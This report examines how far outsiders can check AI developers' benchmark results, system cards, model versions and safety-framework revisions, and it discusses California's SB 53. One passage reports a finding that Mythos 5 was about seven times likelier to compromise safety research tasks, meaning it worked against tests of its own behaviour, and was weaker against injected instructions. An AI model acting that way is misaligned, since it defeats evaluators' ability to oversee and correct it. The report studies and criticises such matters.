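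Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted submitted reports in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined and received no score. The researchers still scored six companies that had submitted no report, and two of these, Anthropic and DeepSeek, responded to their draft scores. Scoring companies without a report limits the benefit of refusing, but ten companies in all went unscored.

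In July 2026, the project's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues expect developers to be more open about training data in the next edition, because European law now requires them to publish a summary of it.

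## Whether readers can check published test results

The Foundation Model Transparency Index records whether a company publishes its test results, but not whether those results are correct. To check them, a reader can repeat the test and compare scores, or study how the developer ran it and judge what the score means. Both require details that most published results leave out.

### How one model gets several scores

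A benchmark score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. The wording of the prompt and the number of solved examples given with each question can both change the score. Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, can make answers differ from one run to the next. A cap on the length of answers may cut a model off before it finishes reasoning. Models usually do better with tools such as a calculator or web search. A tester who counts the best of ten attempts will report a higher score than one who counts only the first. Many benchmarks also exist in several versions, some much harder than others.

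The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model would get 60 per cent of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions in a test. It gets those 20 right, plus 48 of the other 80, and scores 68. The score is accurate but overstates how well the model would do on new questions.

A single decision about scoring can greatly change a published result. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screened prompts for questions about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI engineering. When a filter blocked a question, testers could count the refusal as a failure or have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored the model both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level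 science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5 answered about 56 correctly, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38 that Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5's own score of about 56% and the combined score of about 94% are both accurate, but someone choosing a model for a biology laboratory would need to know which one they were looking at. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because it refused so many of the questions.

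### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators and policy staff while building their website of test results, and used the site's data to audit how people report such results. The June 2026 audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (the paper gives both 101,843 and 101,955). They sorted the results into entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one scoring method.

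| What Reuel and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries lacking at least one setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Average share of those settings reported, where a developer and a third party covered the same model and benchmark (180 cases) | Developers 0.0%, third parties 16.6% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that differed by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% of 181 |

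The first measure is lenient. For an ordinary test, it requires only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps, it also requires the plan for the evaluation and its limits, which none of the entries supplied. An entry could pass without giving the hardware or the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run. If a setting is missing, anyone who repeats the test and gets a different score can't tell whether that setting explains the difference, though the omission doesn't make the original score wrong.

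The comparison between developers and third parties uses the same models and benchmarks for both, so the gap cannot be due only to developers reporting on tests that are harder to document. But the developers' figure of exactly zero is suspicious, because Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that many developers' reports give some basic information about how they ran their tests. Whoever added the developers' scores to the database may have copied the numbers without the settings. Developers may well document their tests worse than third parties do, but the difference is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

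Most results lack a second measurement by anyone, but the 98.2 per cent figure does not mean that developers supplied nearly all of them. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had results only from third parties. Results that came only from the developer were most common for multi-step tasks (15.1 per cent) and general benchmarks (12.5 per cent), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8 per cent). The safety figure is encouraging, though it probably reflects public benchmarks more than the tests for dangerous capabilities that companies run in private.

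Where scores from several organisations could be compared, about half differed by more than the threshold. The paper also reports that only 7.2 per cent of all pairs with several reporting parties showed such a difference. There are roughly 900 of those pairs but only 181 groups of comparable scores, presumably because many parties reported results under different scoring rules. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and possibly unusual sample. The threshold also takes no account of chance, and on a test with 50 questions, a difference of three answers is enough to cross it.

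Some of the disagreements are large. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent across three organisations. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9 per cent for Llama 3.2, and the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 per cent. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with benchmark names. Their software can create false disagreements by merging two benchmarks into one, or hide that several parties ran the same benchmark by splitting it into two.

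The audit's main source is a repository that relies on contributions and automatic collection from leaderboards. The repository is incomplete and over-represents English-language tests and leading models. It also has no separate field for contamination, so the audit could not measure how often testers check for contamination.

Another headline finding is that the typical benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the 28 items of documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as its purpose and known limits. However, they had automatically generated cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, documentation was 93 per cent complete for those with a card and 11 per cent complete for the others. The low typical figure thus seems to come largely from the missing cards, and so reflects the database more than it reflects developers.

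### Claims in words

Developers make many of their safety claims in words rather than scores. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, the public benchmark. Only 38.1 per cent were well supported, and 20.1 per cent had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsupported.

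The abstract does not identify who rated the claims. Mahule is the only named author, so the results may rest on one person's judgement of what counts as good support. The study gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for the overall figure, which is what 412 unrelated claims would produce. Claims from the same card are likely to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. This kind of margin also does not account for the possibility that a second rater might have disagreed.

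In *From Claim to Check*, a smaller study with similar findings, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and could directly verify only about 13 of them (21 per cent) from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what the developer used to run it. Developers could fix the ambiguous wording with almost no effort, but access depends on what they are willing to share.

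*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts on a public test. To check it, a reader needs the prompts, the rules for what counts as a refusal, the scoring method and the exact version of the model. A claim that a model is safe enough to release also needs a reason for the chosen threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers supply the least evidence for the claims with the greatest consequences, which they call an "evidential inversion".

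### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

Claims about whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon are among the most consequential. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for benchmarks in this area, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model to perform well, the results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

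The standard asks developers to explain what a score would imply, ideally before they run the test. In an invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more tests. Readers can then check whether the developer followed its own rule, which is impossible if the developer decides what the score means only after the test.

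STREAM rates how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for describing a bad test thoroughly, which McCaslin and colleagues accept because the description lets experts see that the test is bad. They also warn about developers that report results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. Such a model may look harmless until somebody bypasses them.

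Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, which left 23 to assess. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and the remaining seven were not met by any. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-documented tests each met 11 criteria at least partly, and Google's best met five.

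Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, which affected what readers could conclude. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version, but it still gives a very different impression from a chart of steady progress within one family of models.

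The choice of test format can obscure a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which models chose one correct answer, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI was not concealing the difference, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But few readers would have guessed that the format OpenAI used might be too easy to separate the two models.

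Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so outsiders could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, which have quite different implications for risk. None of the three reports included a sample question for any of the tests, gave full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine them into a judgement about the model.

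Three reports on one type of risk are a narrow sample, and company reports have since grown longer. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections, but acknowledge that other people might apply the criteria differently. Their most useful finding is that each company could improve its report by copying the others. For example, Google gave margins of error for the virology test but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

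### Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Longer documents do not necessarily make results easier to check. Anthropic published a single system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards for public use, and Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

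According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, some on very large amounts of computing power, and some on configurations that the company does not offer to customers. CAISS studied documents rather than testing the models, so it neither confirmed nor refuted these scores. It found similar obstacles in the system cards from OpenAI and Google.

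CAISS could establish how the card presented its own contents. The card included results from the British government's AI safety institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula explains compromising these tasks as working against attempts to test the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions slipped into its input and at handling risks of self-harm. CAISS complained that the card disclosed these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

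In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That description summarised Anthropic's own automated assessment of a range of behaviours, whereas the British result concerned one kind of task, so both may be accurate. Readers also cannot tell from a sevenfold increase how common the behaviour is, since it could be a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent. But anyone who read only the announcement would have missed the most worrying result. Anthropic deserves credit for including that result in the card, where CAISS could find it.

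CAISS credited Anthropic with telling readers more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors', but noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. It also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. This was probably the safeguard covering requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic later changed that safeguard, and the revised card describes it as passing such requests to an Opus model, much as Fable 5's other safeguards did. Before the change, an outside tester might have recorded a poor score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it.

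The openly announced safeguards also hindered testers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions, so it could hardly use the public model to check Anthropic's results in those fields. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

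### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a tester who has every question and setting might be testing a different model from the one described in the system card. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that run models from several developers. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed. A company can make such a change without altering the model itself, by rewriting the model's standing instructions, adjusting a safety filter, or sending some requests to a different model.

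All nine companies put a version or date in their models' names, and seven published numerical safety results. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the scores. If an auditor ran the same tests and got worse results, OpenAI could truthfully reply that the auditor might have tested a different version.

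Anthropic came closest to letting readers check its results. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released version, which customers can request by a fixed name. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but those figures do not describe the product on sale. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the name always leads to the same model.

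Other model names are meant to point to new versions over time. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive documented releases. It announced them, but a business that had built the name into its software would have switched models without changing its code. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a service for developers disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

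Users of Perspective API had the same problem when Jigsaw retrained its classifier without announcing every change. Abraham and Bucknall argue that the problem is avoidable, because one host, Replicate, already labels each version with a code computed from its contents. Any change to the contents produces a new code, and older versions remain available, so a tester can record the code and return to the same version later. Such codes would not fully solve the problem for a closed model, since outsiders cannot compute them and would have to trust the company to run the version it names.

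Contracts may also discourage checking. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five forbid certain uses by competitors, in language that might extend to benchmarking. An academic with no competing product probably has little to fear from these clauses, though the uncertainty could still deter some people. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research, auditing and governance.

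Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a company must report a change. A large shift in capabilities or in what the model refuses would require new safety tests. A smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would go into a public log. They suggest regularly changing the prompts that regulators use, or keeping some of them secret, because companies could otherwise hold behaviour steady on those prompts and let it drift elsewhere.

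Only one person scored the companies, although a second person checked the evidence for each score. They looked only at public information, and some companies may keep exact internal records of which model they tested and which they serve. Such records would help an investigator with legal powers, but not an ordinary reader.

### Why developers withhold details, and what they could do instead

Developers have defensible reasons for some of these omissions. A sample question about enhancing a virus might teach someone how to do it. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues accept an example with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. OpenAI published redacted questions like this in 2024, so the risk of misuse does not explain why none of the three reports in 2025 included any.

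If a developer publishes all of a test's questions, they may end up in its next model's training data. This risk of contamination is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but a weak reason to withhold them all. Reed and colleagues point out that releasing one question carries much less risk and still gives readers some idea of what the test measures.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. The prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model may be commercially valuable and may also help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer publish what it can and show the rest to an independent party, which would then state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the same for any sensitive detail, and name government AI safety institutes as possible reviewers. Readers would still have to trust someone about the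 unpublished details, but they would no longer rely only on the company that wants to sell the model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and limit what developers can conclude from evidence they keep to themselves. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper about a frontier model, along with the evidence needed to check it. Authors would release enough for others to repeat the test or, if publishing that would be unsafe, show the evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If neither is possible, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release.

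This rule would give developers a reason to grant reviewers access, because they would otherwise have to give up their strongest claims. It would most affect tests for the most dangerous capabilities, about which the public most wants reassurance, but reassurance that nobody can check is not worth much. The larger difficulty is that a conference can enforce its rules only on papers submitted to it, while companies publish system cards on their own websites, where no editor can make them narrow a claim.

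## Unannounced changes to companies' safety frameworks

A company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, including its promises about models it has yet to release. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent, and said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. In June 2026, the company replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable, and published no account of the change. A reader of the framework in July could not have checked the model's score against a limit.

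To hold a company to a promise, people need to know what the promise was and when it changed. An auditor who has only the current version of a safety framework will treat it as the standard, even where the company has quietly relaxed a requirement.

Companies can have good reasons to revise a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a company may learn that its original commitments were badly calibrated, or may simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice. But they also found revisions that made commitments vaguer without explanation. Google DeepMind, for instance, replaced the names of three councils that might oversee its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is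 applying what it has learned or backing out of its commitments.

### What counts as a silent change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this change companies disclose. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, including translations and files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

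A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a sentence is material only if it changes the sentence's strength, as replacing "will" with "may" does. Microsoft made a material change when it went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve.

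Zhu then read each company's account of the revision and sorted the material changes into three groups. A change is announced if a reader could learn from the account that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its type without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account does not identify even the type.

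The notes that Anthropic published with version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, illustrate the first two groups. Anthropic stated that it would share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, so a reader knows exactly what changed. It also said that it had revised its threshold for automated research and development "to better track the threat model of concern", which does not reveal whether the threshold went up or down.

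The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has two forms:

strict rate = (partially announced changes + silent changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026 shows how the measure works. The company published a redline, a copy of the policy that marks every insertion and deletion. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found five material changes. Four weakened existing commitments, and the fifth added a new one. All five appear in the redline, so both rates are zero out of five.

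Zhu then used only Anthropic's two written summaries, not the redline. These announced three of the five changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partially announced a fourth, because it mentions "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" but not how that use changed. Neither summary mentioned the fifth, which concerned when risk reports cover models used inside the company. The strict rate, which counts the partially announced change as unannounced, is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts it as announced, is 1 out of 5, or 20 per cent.

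On its website, Anthropic described this revision as "two minor updates" plus edits for style and clarity, and said neither update significantly changed the policy's substance. That doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu, since a change can alter a company's obligations without mattering much. But the silent revision rate weights every material change equally, whether it concerns the date of a review or a decision to stop training a model.

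### How much companies announced

Zhu could not calculate a rate of unannounced changes for xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of any of them. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The rate of unannounced changes was therefore 64 per cent on the strict measure, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 30 per cent on the lenient measure, which does not.

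| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate (%) | Lenient rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48 | 11 |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56 | 15 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57 | 24 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67 | 42 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67 | 31 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71 | 25 |
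| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75 | 41 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86 | 62 |

OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. In the next version of its framework, it kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation and did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog. In version 3.0 of its own framework, Anthropic dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, also without announcing it.

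Other companies have reported plainly when they weakened their frameworks. Meta's changelog, for example, recorded that its response to a model at the "high" risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so critics could identify the change.

### Redlines, lists and announcements

An itemised changelog lists individual changes, while a narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in an announcement. The strict rate was 61 per cent for itemised changelogs and 70 per cent for narrative accounts. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu recalculated it for all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight pairs "narrative". About one in eight of these labellings produced a gap at least as large, so the study does not show that lists work better than prose.

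Length did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not clearly announce two-thirds of the material changes. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate.

Zhu argues that the number of separate items a company lists is what matters. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions). With only eight pairs, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. It also weakens to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes they had to cover.

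The case for redlines is stronger, but partly by definition, because a redline marks every edit. Readers still have to work out which edits matter. In the redline for version 3.1, nine of the 15 blocks of edits produced the five material changes, and the other six were editorial. Companies also choose when to publish a redline. Only Anthropic has published any, for five of its eight revisions (the paper says seven). It did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision. This may be because a redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text.

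### Whether companies are quieter about weaker commitments

Most worryingly, Zhu found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the figure is still 70 per cent.

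But the 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 new commitments. If these are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Companies usually loosened existing commitments when they altered them, though Zhu's count does not establish whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new commitment does not necessarily compensate for a lost one.

Companies also announced weakenings less often. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings and 62 per cent of additions. Weakenings were more often unannounced than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs. If both were equally likely to go unannounced, the chance of seeing this in at least seven pairs would be about 1 in 28.

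However, the size of the gap depends heavily on Google DeepMind, which did not clearly announce any of its 23 weakenings but announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, the strict rates are 65 per cent for weakenings and 59 per cent for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu recalculated the 75 per cent figure without each company in turn, but did not do the same for this comparison.

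The gap also nearly disappears on the lenient reading, which counts 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings as silent. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a change whether it weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when it was a weakening. Microsoft described its change from six-monthly to yearly discussions as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but it removed the number and dates from one danger threshold. The threshold had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and the new version refers only to "historical rates".

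### How far to trust the count

Zhu designed the categories, wrote the rules and decided the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding and carried out the repeat rounds, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied, though its two revisions have fairly typical rates.

Partially announced changes were hard to distinguish from silent ones. After three repeat runs disagreed with the original coding, Zhu re-examined 249 of the 710 rows. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The revisions made companies look better, so they don't suggest that Zhu was protecting a striking result. But the size of the drop shows that the lenient rate is fragile, so the strict rate is safer to quote.

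Zhu then had two other Claude models code a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's coding on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The models mostly disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partially announced. The overall result was similar, with strict rates for the sample of 52 and 55 per cent, against Zhu's 58. However, all the coding followed rules that Zhu had written, and a person with different views might have written different ones.

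One of Zhu's main examples shows how much these comparisons depend on interpretation. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. Zhu compares this commitment with a passage in version 2.0 of the company's framework that promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and codes the change as a silent weakening. But Zhu also quotes a passage from version 2.2 in which Anthropic still promised to pause training in certain circumstances. Another reader might conclude that Anthropic had narrowed its promise to pause rather than replaced it.

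The rate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. Suppose a company announces one change but says nothing about dropping a sentence that promised tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The silent revision rate is one in two if that sentence counts as one commitment, and three in four if it counts as three. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. This method favoured companies, because it counted an entire section as announced if the company had announced any change in it.

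Nobody has calculated comparable rates for other documents, such as banks' risk policies, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually likely to leave changes unannounced. Zhu has released the documents, quotations and coding decisions, so anyone who doubts a decision can check it against the text.

### Oversight or concealment

One of two explanations Zhu considers is that companies leave changes out unintentionally. It draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Vaughan found that specialisation had prevented any one part of the organisation from seeing all of the organisation's departures from the rules. The people who write an AI company's changelog may similarly record the changes they intended and miss how the revision affected individual commitments. This would explain why so many accounts describe a revision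 by theme.

It would not explain why changes that weakened a framework were less visible than changes that strengthened it. That pattern better fits organisations whose formal structure is detached from their work, since they have a reason to display new commitments and say little about those they loosen. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to mislead, because the people writing the changelog may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

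For most of the companies, an innocent oversight is enough of an explanation, because the difference is small without Google DeepMind. It is a less convincing explanation for Google DeepMind, because whoever wrote that the definitions had been "sharpened" evidently knew that they had changed. The writer may sincerely have thought the new wording was better, but a threshold without a number is harder for outsiders to check.

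A company can also weaken a promise openly. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If so, the strict promise gave Anthropic a reason to understate its systems' capabilities in the safety reports meant to show that it was keeping that promise. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting constraints was better than retaining commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

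Being open about the reasons for a change does not undo the reliance people had placed on the old promise. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic was also open mainly about the best-known change. On Zhu's strict reading, it did not clearly announce 58 of the revision's 86 material changes.

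### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, state its direction and let readers check the list against the text. A redline would also meet this requirement. Existing rules require less: California's SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed. A company could satisfy either rule with a paragraph about the revision's themes. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's influence.

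Listing the changes to a safety policy should take a company little work, since it presumably knows what it is changing. Even for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the list would have had only 86 entries. Anthropic already promises in its policy to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log", but the entry for version 3.0 just calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation.

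The company would still decide which changes were material and whether each one strengthened or weakened the framework, and it could call a weakening a clarification. Zhu acknowledges that a developer might comply in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the important ones. A list together with a redline would make this harder, because readers could look for marked passages missing from the list.

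Readers also need the earlier versions of a framework to check whether its changelog is accurate. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, whose changelog describes four versions issued between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them. A rule that requires developers to list changes would also need to require them to keep earlier versions public.

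European regulators could start checking for unannounced changes without a new law. Companies that have signed the code of practice must send each update of their safety framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the office can compare versions itself and ask about anything the company left out.

### The AI Policy Watchtower

Until companies have a duty to announce changes to their frameworks, outsiders have to find the changes themselves. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to the companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. Readers could have noticed the change only if they had kept the earlier file, which covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced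 ones. The new file covered only models that would exceed them.

Zhu describes the Watchtower as the closest predecessor to the study, but notes that it does not define a rate or test the reliability of its judgements. Its strength is that it can question a company soon after a decision. The Midas Project also looks for cases in which a company leaves its wording unchanged but does not seem to follow it. Gallagher, writing in the organisation's newsletter, uses such cases to argue that companies should not write the standards by which others judge them, so the cases are not a neutral sample of how companies behave.

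Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the organisation asked again, Google said that it had also carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

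A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean that people had used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. The Midas Project could not confirm this, and Google was not obliged to answer its questions.

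## California's law on safety reports and its lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general can compel a company to answer questions, a power the Midas Project lacks. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires AI companies to publish much of what they had been publishing voluntarily. That year, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law several times, and the state sued OpenAI under older laws over its safety practices and its public assurances about them.

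### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

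The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover biased face recognition, which prompted the first model cards.

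| Duty | Which developers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large | The public |
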